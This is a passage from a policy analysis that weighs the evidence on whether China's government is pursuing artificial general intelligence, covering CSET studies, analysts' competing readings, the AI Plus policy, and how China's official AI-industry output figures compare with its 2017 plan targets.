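In July 2023, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* compared these declarations with scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Hannas, Chang and two colleagues began with a dozen topics they considered obstacles to AGI, including memory, common-sense reasoning, perception and artificial emotion. They searched for these in Chinese and English, then looked for more papers by the same authors and institutions. After discarding thousands of papers on routine applications such as driverless cars and drones, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. They concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were "genuine".

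The papers show that many capable Chinese scientists work on problems whose solutions would help to build AGI. They are weaker evidence of a national goal, because computer scientists in most countries study perception, memory and reasoning. Only 61 of the papers discuss AGI itself without addressing one of the specific obstacles. The study that selected the papers did not compare China with any other country, though it acknowledges that a comparison would be useful. It also acknowledges that the selection depended on expert opinion that outsiders could not reproduce.

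Their best support for the earlier list is that 17 of the 20 organizations in its first two parts appeared again, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. This evidence is partly circular, because they had searched for scientists they already knew from earlier CSET work and taken papers from the websites of AI institutes, which made the familiar names more likely to appear.

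They also found that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the total. That figure overstates Beijing's share, because the count credits each paper to every institution its authors list. The 370 Chinese institutions average 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 credits for only 850 papers. The five Beijing institutions hold about 41 percent of those credits, so the research is still concentrated there.

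Funding would be a better test of national commitment, and the 2022 study gives some figures. China's main science foundation made 118 grants for research on AI and the brain in 2018 and 2019, worth $13.7 million. Two unusually large grants to scientists in Wuhan added $13 million. The recorded total is less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave to start CSET, though the records were incomplete and local governments often add their own funds. A brain-science park in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion, a large sum for research that combines neuroscience and AI, though the research's medical value alone could justify some of it.

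### Brains and robots

In January 2025, CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* argued that China was investing in language models while also pursuing other routes to general AI, and recommended that the US government do the same. An observer who tracked only advanced chips and the size of language models would miss these other routes. If language models reached a limit, a country that had pursued alternatives could gain an advantage.

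*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied this argument to embodied AI, which can learn by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. A language model learns about a cup mainly from text or pictures, while a robot can pick one up and find out that it is slippery. Many leading Chinese scientists think this kind of experience is necessary for AGI. The paper quotes about a dozen of them and cites a 2024 guide from China's standards library that grades embodied systems, with AGI as the highest grade.

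In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, said that China needed to explore *tongyong rengong zhineng* through several paths. Seven years earlier Li Meng, who held the same rank, had treated strong AI as a distant prospect. Wu's remark suggests that officials had become more interested in the subject, though the Chinese term is ambiguous.

Government support for robots is harder to interpret. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion), which are industrial targets much like those in the 2017 plan. *Embodied AI*, a report by the German China research institute MERICS, presents the same policies as an attempt to transform the country's robotics industry, which already has the world's largest stock of industrial robots.

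Hannas and colleagues reply that Chinese scientists and policymakers see "no contradiction" between practical uses of AI and AGI. A government probably can want both, but one that only wanted better factories would buy the same robots, so the purchases don't show that it also wants AGI. The authors concede that embodiment will not lead to AGI automatically and that much of the research may only produce more useful robots. Their claim that language models have "limited reasoning ability" has also become less credible, because the most capable systems of 2026, in both China and America, came from the approach they considered overrated.

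### Wuhan

Hannas, Chang and Chou's most detailed case is Wuhan, an inland city of universities and factories. They admitted in 2022 that they had at first overlooked its importance. Their *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes two projects there. In May 2021, Huawei, a local development zone and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city's industry and research. In November 2022, a group from Peking University set up a second institute in the same zone, with BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, as chief scientist.

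The second institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. Its developers want officials to use it to test policies, monitor population flows and get early warning of trouble. They gather data from individuals and public services. They hope that an AI that learns from a whole city, with values chosen in advance, will become more generally intelligent than one trained on text. Version 1.0 was running by October 2024. Hannas and his co-authors think the simulator could be the start of a national system, and worry about what that would do to personal freedom.

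The simulator is good evidence that a well-connected scientist can get local government support for an unusual theory of AGI. The evidence for a national AGI plan is weaker. To show that the state backs the simulator, the authors quote a January 2025 funding guide from the national science foundation. In the quoted passage, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many AI agents but doesn't mention Wuhan. The authors call the document a guide for AGI research, but the later paper on robots translates the title of what is evidently the same document as "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI". As in the 2017 plan, generalizable AI doesn't necessarily mean AGI.

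The Wuhan paper also defines AGI more strictly than the same team's earlier 850-paper study. It uses the term in the usual human-level sense and says that China's national government shares this goal. For other Chinese institutions doing AGI research, it refers readers to the earlier study, which counted work on "broadly capable" AI. It therefore supports a claim about human-level AI with evidence gathered under a looser definition.

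Wuhan's computing capacity isn't evidence of a crash program either. The AI Computing Center that hosts the platform's main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400 quadrillion calculations a second, in September 2024. If that figure uses the precision normal for AI training, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match it, and leading laboratories train models on tens of thousands of chips. The whole city expected to have 75 times as much capacity in 2025, but its companies, universities and government offices needed that capacity too.

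Hannas and colleagues recommended watching closely for signs that Beijing was copying the Wuhan system elsewhere. They also thought America could learn from China's willingness to try several approaches to AGI and to use AI in industry early. Their proposals are far more modest than the Manhattan Project the commission proposed.

### Johnson's single strategy

CSET's researchers mostly began with laboratories, while Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation began with the Party leadership. He argued in October 2025 that AGI had moved from an implicit aim to an explicit national goal.

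Johnson first cites the 2017 plan's general AI research topic, then a Politburo study session in October 2018 where Xi Jinping called AI a strategic lever in global competition and urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones". Johnson acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term AGI, but thinks the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". Xi did ask for basic research and major breakthroughs, but those could be in chips, computer vision or any other part of AI.

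Besides BIGAI and the city of Beijing's measures, Johnson cites Anhui province's three-year plan for general AI and a contest there that drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025, Shanghai included embodied, scientific and brain-inspired intelligence in a general AI program. These local efforts are his best evidence, because the governments used the disputed term and spent money on it. But the Anhui contest, like the one in Inner Mongolia, was for applications of existing systems.

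Johnson then traces the term to central government policy. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" and models for particular industries. That August the State Council issued its AI Plus policy, which promoted AI agents and set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. The passages he quotes don't support this, because a general large model (*tongyong da moxing*) is a product such as a chatbot that companies can adapt to many jobs. The 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions such models separately from *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence). Johnson wrote before that plan came out, but its wording is a reason not to treat the two terms as the same.

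Johnson's explanation of how the system works is more persuasive. Under what Chinese officials call the "new national system", the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products. He argues that spreading AI and seeking AGI are "two inseparable pillars" of this system. Wider use brings in money and public support, and frontier research gives the country control over the technology.

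This answers people who think a focus on applications rules out an interest in AGI. But it also makes Johnson's argument very hard to disprove, since he can count any factory chatbot as part of an AGI strategy. The two aims compete for some resources, above all scarce chips. Johnson's case would be much stronger if he showed that officials had moved chips from ordinary commercial uses to an AGI laboratory, but he presents no evidence of this.

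### Company ambitions

Johnson also cites Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), who said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Wu expects AI to learn from the physical world and improve itself until it surpasses people. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, describes itself as dedicated to "making AGI a reality". *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian's 2026 article for ChinaTalk, reports Liang as saying that the laboratory is betting on three routes: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle several kinds of data. The heads of Z.ai and MiniMax have also described routes to AGI.

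These statements disprove the claim that nobody in China is trying to build AGI. Johnson goes further and treats Wu's speech as a sign that the Party-state considers AGI attainable and necessary. The Chinese state has more influence over companies than the American government does, so we can infer from the companies' ambitions what the state is willing to allow, but not that it shares those ambitions. Alibaba sells cloud computing and gains from excitement about AI, and Z.ai's chief executive gave the interview Qian quotes just before his company went public.

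Even if executives' remarks did reveal state policy, not all of them suggest that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said that China concentrates on practical problems while America pursues AGI, although CSET found that Huawei was planning for general AI by 2030. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, thinks that bringing AI to everyone matters more to the country than AGI.

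Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", or interested but not convinced. She thinks the push for AGI comes mainly from scientists and companies, who describe their work in the language of official policy to win support. Chinese researchers had long been optimistic about AGI. In an international survey cited in CSET's 2022 study, their median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 28 years away, compared with 76 years for American researchers. Some Chinese researchers have also spoken to the top leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, sees AGI as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world.

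Qian's account fits the evidence better than Johnson's does. It explains why AGI institutes receive public money even though the subject gets half a sentence in national plans, and why approaches differ so much between laboratories. It also allows for change, since scientists who are good at persuading officials may eventually succeed.

She also warns against relying on what Chinese organizations say about AGI. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. American laboratories would describe both as steps toward AI that improves itself, but neither Chinese organization used that label. An analyst who searched only for the term "AGI" could overlook some of the most important work.

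### How far behind China is

By December 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best public American models by some months, compared with the one or two years the congressional commission had reported for early 2024. The real gap may be larger, because the leading American companies also have more powerful models they have not released.

Being close to the frontier shows that Chinese companies are capable, but it is weak evidence of what their government wants. A company that sells chatbots has to keep up with its competitors whether or not Beijing cares about AGI. Still, if China's leaders decided to pursue AGI, they would not start far behind. Their main handicap would be a shortage of advanced chips, which Qian thinks is one reason Chinese scientists favor theories of AGI that depend on robots and factories. Many American researchers expect AI that automates its own development to widen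 the lead of whoever has it first, in which case even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

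## The industrial-policy reading and the plan's targets in 2026

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who studies Chinese technology policy, accepts much of the evidence that Chinese companies want AGI. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), an essay for his newsletter High Capacity, he lists the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba among those who discuss AGI openly. But he is puzzled that the government doesn't seem to share their goal. He notes that the 2017 plan mentions general AI only once, and that AI Plus, the State Council's 2025 policy, doesn't refer to it directly.

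Chan thinks Chinese officials are unsure how fast AI will improve and whether current methods can lead to AGI. Some American executives give very short timelines, such as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Chinese policy documents set dates for adopting AI but not for reaching any level of ability. A DeepSeek researcher publicly warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years.

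Chan also finds less belief in China that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University that once someone has shown that a technical method works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes improve on it. A government that believed this would have little reason to pay for a crash program. But Yao works for a company, and Chan quotes no official who makes the same argument.

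Chan thinks Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that what mattered was who could make the most of it. The internet comparison fits the history well, since AI Plus is modeled on the earlier Internet+ policy.

One piece of Chan's evidence is weaker than he suggests. After the Politburo's 2023 statement on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Party newspaper, People's Daily, published an explanatory article, which he cites to show that officials meant "general-purpose AI". But the passage he translates says that general AI can draw inferences in a human-like way and is "also known as strong AI", the term Li Meng had used in 2017. The article therefore better supports the AGI translation, though it also described the technology as in its early stages.

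### Signs of a sprint

Because a government could hide its intentions, Chan also looks at what Beijing does. In February 2026, he saw none of the actions he would expect if it were sprinting toward AGI: importing as many advanced American chips as possible, taking control of private data centers and pooling their chips, and stopping companies from giving their best models away.

Developments later in 2026 are less clear. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect Chinese chipmakers. But in March the government's annual work report promised new projects on "hyper-scale intelligent computing clusters". That is well short of seizing Alibaba's data centers, but it points toward larger concentrations of chips. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, Xi again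 praised open source, and the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to close their models. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, and suggests that the laboratories may be too confident.

Chan's tests can detect a sprint to AGI but would probably miss a slower effort. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years might also protect its chipmakers and let companies share models for now. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) himself described China's drive to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Chinese-made chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Officials would want a domestic chip industry whether they planned to use it for AGI, phones or weapons.

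### The believer and the skeptic

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a "Believer" who thinks China is racing to AGI and a "Skeptic" who doesn't. The Believer points out that Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. The Skeptic replies that when the industry ministry included *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a funding round, listing it alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, the projects were to set up data centers with just 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. The Skeptic also puts spending on the 2017 plan's megaproject at only $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. If that figure is right, the cynics Ding mentioned were closer to the truth about megaprojects than he was.

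The Believer's best example of funding is a Bank of China program announced in January 2025, worth 1 trillion RMB ($140 billion) over five years. Li Meng, by then a former vice-minister, helped chair the launch. The Skeptic calculates that the program comes to $28 billion a year, compared with an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. The Chinese money was also for robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and cautious state banks would manage it. The Believer replies that the bank's chairman had named computing centers as a priority. The amount spent on them so far would be a better guide to the program than its total.

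They also disagree about why China had no cluster of 100,000 advanced chips. The Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across many small and often underused sites. The Skeptic concludes that investors didn't believe in AGI. That doesn't quite follow, because rival companies and local governments owned those chips and had their own reasons not to pool them. Still, a central government that urgently wanted AGI could have pushed the owners to pool their chips.

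ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, particularly on government policy, but warned that things could change. Its comparisons of company valuations are the most outdated part, because Z.ai and MiniMax have since gone public. The verdict also depends on ChinaTalk's strict definition of "AGI-pilled", which requires someone to expect AGI within years rather than decades and to think this justifies very large investments. An official who hoped China would build AGI by 2045 would not meet this definition, but would still have AGI as a goal.

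### Several races

The Brookings commentary argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. It shares much of its argument and several examples with Chan's testimony, so it isn't independent support for his essay.

The claim about physical products is convincing. Several Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad, and the robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Efficiency is less clearly separate from the race to AGI. DeepSeek found ways to make its models attend to less text at a time, and Moonshot trained a model to run on less precise numbers, which saves memory. A laboratory that wants AGI but has few chips needs these techniques. Brookings also accepts that the Chinese approach is "partly driven by necessity". Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American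 companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies may therefore look uninterested in a race to AGI when they can't afford one.

Brookings says Chinese companies discuss AGI less, with exceptions such as the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chan's own essay lists more exceptions, and Qian criticizes Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory focused on AGI. A 2026 article in The Wire China makes a similar complaint. It blames the surprise at two strong Chinese releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, on analysts who had inferred from Beijing's interest in economic growth that China was "not AGI-pilled". This is a good correction to anyone who judges the companies by the government's policies, but it doesn't show that the government has changed its own goal.

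### A race with one side

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a more political argument in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders mainly wanted to move the economy away from cheap exports. The Party's 2024 resolution on reform led to a law in April 2025 that promised private companies stronger rights. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw the law as a sign that the state was loosening control, which would be unusual for a government organizing a Manhattan Project for AGI.

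Ó hÉigeartaigh made the broader case in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage, apparently from that paper, which says that the US-China race began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West. Many of them would gain from the policies they recommend. Transformer gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

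The same passage says that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. That claim was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, because several Chinese companies with strong models say they want AGI and so are at least trying to compete. The argument still holds for governments, since nobody has produced evidence of a Chinese state program on the scale that American advocates of a race describe.

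Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also see a "strong appetite" in China for cooperation on AI risks. Their evidence includes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched with government support in February 2025, and a Chinese action plan for global AI governance. ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and public statements alone can't settle the matter. Actions that hold back Chinese companies are better evidence. For example, Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for general use.

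### AI Plus

The State Council (2025) issued its AI Plus policy on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It sets goals for how widely people and organizations use AI, but has no output targets in yuan.

| Year | AI Plus goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70 percent "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents, and broad use of AI in the six fields |
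| 2030 | Over 90 percent penetration, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The policy doesn't define penetration. Its list of smart devices includes connected cars, phones, computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. The 90 percent target should be easy to reach if officials count every phone with an AI assistant, but it would be much harder if they counted only businesses whose agents do substantial work.

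Most of the text reads like the longer lists in the 2017 plan, with sections on farm machinery, childcare, disaster prevention and public tenders, but a different agency coordinates it. The science ministry ran the 2017 plan, while the State Council gave coordination of AI Plus to the NDRC, the economic planning agency. In January 2026, eight bodies led by the industry ministry (MIIT) published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, and the science ministry was not among them. These assignments are good evidence for the industrial-policy reading, because they put the main AI policy under officials whose job is economic growth.

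AI Plus also covers frontier research. The State Council asked for basic theory, "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures, and faster breakthroughs in building extremely large computing clusters. It also encouraged researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". Hannas and his colleagues could reasonably cite the "multi-path" wording, which resembles what Chinese scientists say about routes to AGI. But a government might write the same thing because it didn't know which kind of AI would work best. The policy sets no research budget, and its only numerical goals are for adoption.

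### Has China met the output targets?

The growth that the 2017 plan required can be worked out from Ding's estimate of about 15 billion RMB for 2017. To reach 150 billion in three years, the core AI industry had to grow each year by

(150 / 15)^(1/3) − 1 = 1.15, or 115 percent.

After that, the targets required only 22 percent a year to 2025 and 20 percent a year to 2030.

According to official figures, China's core AI industry has already passed the plan's last size target, 1 trillion RMB by 2030. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced in March 2026 that the industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion RMB ($173.9 billion) in 2025, three times the target for that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). A month earlier, Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) had given the ministry's figure as over 1 trillion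 RMB, which is also above the 2030 target.

Other counts differ so much that it is hard to know what officials are measuring. The early figures come from a vice-minister of industry, quoted in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, whose data Xinhua reported in January 2021. For 2024, the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) gives another CAICT figure, while the Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the capital's industry at nearly 350 billion RMB, half the national total. The largest figure comes from a second institute under the ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), and is reported in Ma's *China's AI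 core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (2026).

| Year | Who counted | Category | Output in RMB | Plan's core target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Industry ministry | Core AI industry | 51 billion | none |
| 2020 | CAICT | AI industry | 303.1 billion | over 150 billion |
| 2024 | CAICT | Core AI industry | over 900 billion | none |
| 2024 | Beijing government (implied) | Core AI industries | about 700 billion | none |
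| 2025 | Industry ministry | Core AI industry | over 1.2 trillion | over 400 billion |
| 2025 | CCID | "Core industries for smart economy" | 4.77 trillion | over 400 billion |

China may have missed the 2020 target. To meet it, the industry would have had to almost triple in a year from the figure the vice-minister announced for 2019. Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) reports a forecast by the Internet Society of China of less than half the target. But CAICT's figure for 2020 is twice the target. CAICT reported growth of 15.1 percent that year, which implies about 263 billion RMB in 2019, or five times the vice-minister's figure. CAICT and the ministry were clearly counting different things, and CAICT's report did not use the word "core".

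Comparing the ministry's 51 billion with its later 1.2 trillion would therefore exaggerate the growth. CAICT's figures for 2020 and 2025 may be more comparable, since the same institute produced both. They imply growth of about 32 percent a year, still faster than the plan required after 2020.

### What counts as "core"

CAICT's later breakdown suggests that the category may have widened to include more applications. In Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), the institute attributes 55 percent of the industry to applications, 38 percent to a "foundational" segment and 7 percent to models and frameworks. The 2016 document that Ding used as a guide separated core technologies from products such as smart cars and robots. If the applications are mostly such products, most would have fallen outside the core in 2017.

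Leaving out applications reduces the 1.2 trillion RMB to about 540 billion. China would then have met the plan's 2025 target but would be only a little over halfway to the 2030 one. This test is rough because some of the applications, such as speech recognition software, probably belonged in the core from the start, and the foundational segment may include ordinary data center equipment. Still, it shows that China could have met the 2025 target without a wider definition, while its early success on the 2030 target may depend on one.

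CAICT's figures are also inconsistent. Growth of 40 percent in 2025 implies about 857 billion RMB in 2024, but the institute had earlier reported more than 900 billion. It may have revised the estimate or changed what it counted. In August 2026, nine years after the State Council set numerical targets for the AI sector, CAICT was still leading the drafting of standards to define the sector and identify AI companies.

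Statisticians were working on the same problem. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), an abstract for a conference in Malta, proposes counting computing services, data services, algorithmic models and "intelligent terminals" as part of the core industry. It describes trial calculations for provinces, so it doesn't explain the minister's national figure. But "intelligent terminals" could include phones and robots, which would again make the core larger than the 2016 document suggests.

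Officials have been slower to declare success on the plan's larger target, for "related industries". In March 2026 the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion RMB by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The 2017 plan gave the same figure and date. CCID expects 12.6 trillion RMB by 2030 from what it calls core industries, but its "core" is evidently closer to the plan's related industries than to the plan's core.

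### Laws, safety and rank

Progress on the plan's other goals is harder to judge. The plan called for China to have initial AI laws and regulations and a capacity to assess and control AI safety by 2025. China has binding rules for generative AI and a working system for registering models. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city had more than 200 registered models in January 2026, or 30 percent of the national total. That implies nearly 700 nationwide.

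However, China has no general AI law. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that the State Council had been working on one since mid-2023 with the science ministry's support. In August 2025, AI Plus still called for officials to "advance legislative work". The goal for laws is therefore met only if regulations on particular uses are enough, which the word "initial" in the goal arguably allows.

Safety assessment is also partly in place. Chatbots must pass tests before release, though many of the questions are about politics. AI Plus called for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It named opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms as dangers, but said little about people losing control of very capable systems.

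China has probably met the 2025 goal of leading the world in some technologies and applications. Li Lecheng said it ranked first in downloads of open-source models over the previous year, and Chan also testified that Chinese models had passed American ones on that measure. Adoption at home is harder to judge. According to Li, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. This suggests progress on what Ding calls China's diffusion deficit, but a factory that bought one inspection camera could count as an adopter. China is still some way from the 2030 goal of leading in AI overall, since American models remain ahead and Chinese companies have far less computing power.

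### What the output figures show

The official figures suggest that the plan was more than boilerplate, since officials rarely keep measuring a category that nobody cares about. Creemers was right to say it was "not a moonshot", but nine years later ministers were still reporting on its "core AI industry" and the NDRC was still using its 10 trillion RMB figure.

They are weaker evidence that the plan caused the growth. In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, the research firm iResearch expected China's AI industry to exceed 450 billion RMB by 2025, not far above the plan's target. The actual figure was much higher. Wider definitions and a worldwide boom in language models, which the State Council could not have planned in 2017, probably explain much of the difference. By CAICT's percentages, about half of the growth in 2025 came from the foundational segment, whose products companies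 in many countries were also buying heavily.

The figures are even weaker evidence of whether China is pursuing AGI. China could have reached 1 trillion RMB by selling phones, cars and factory software, with no laboratory trying to match human intelligence. It could also have missed the target while the government funded a serious AGI program, which would spend money for years before it sold anything. Revenue from models and frameworks, the segment closest to AGI research, grew by 189 percent in 2025 to about 84 billion RMB ($12 billion). No other part of the industry grew as fast, but a successful chatbot business would produce the same growth.
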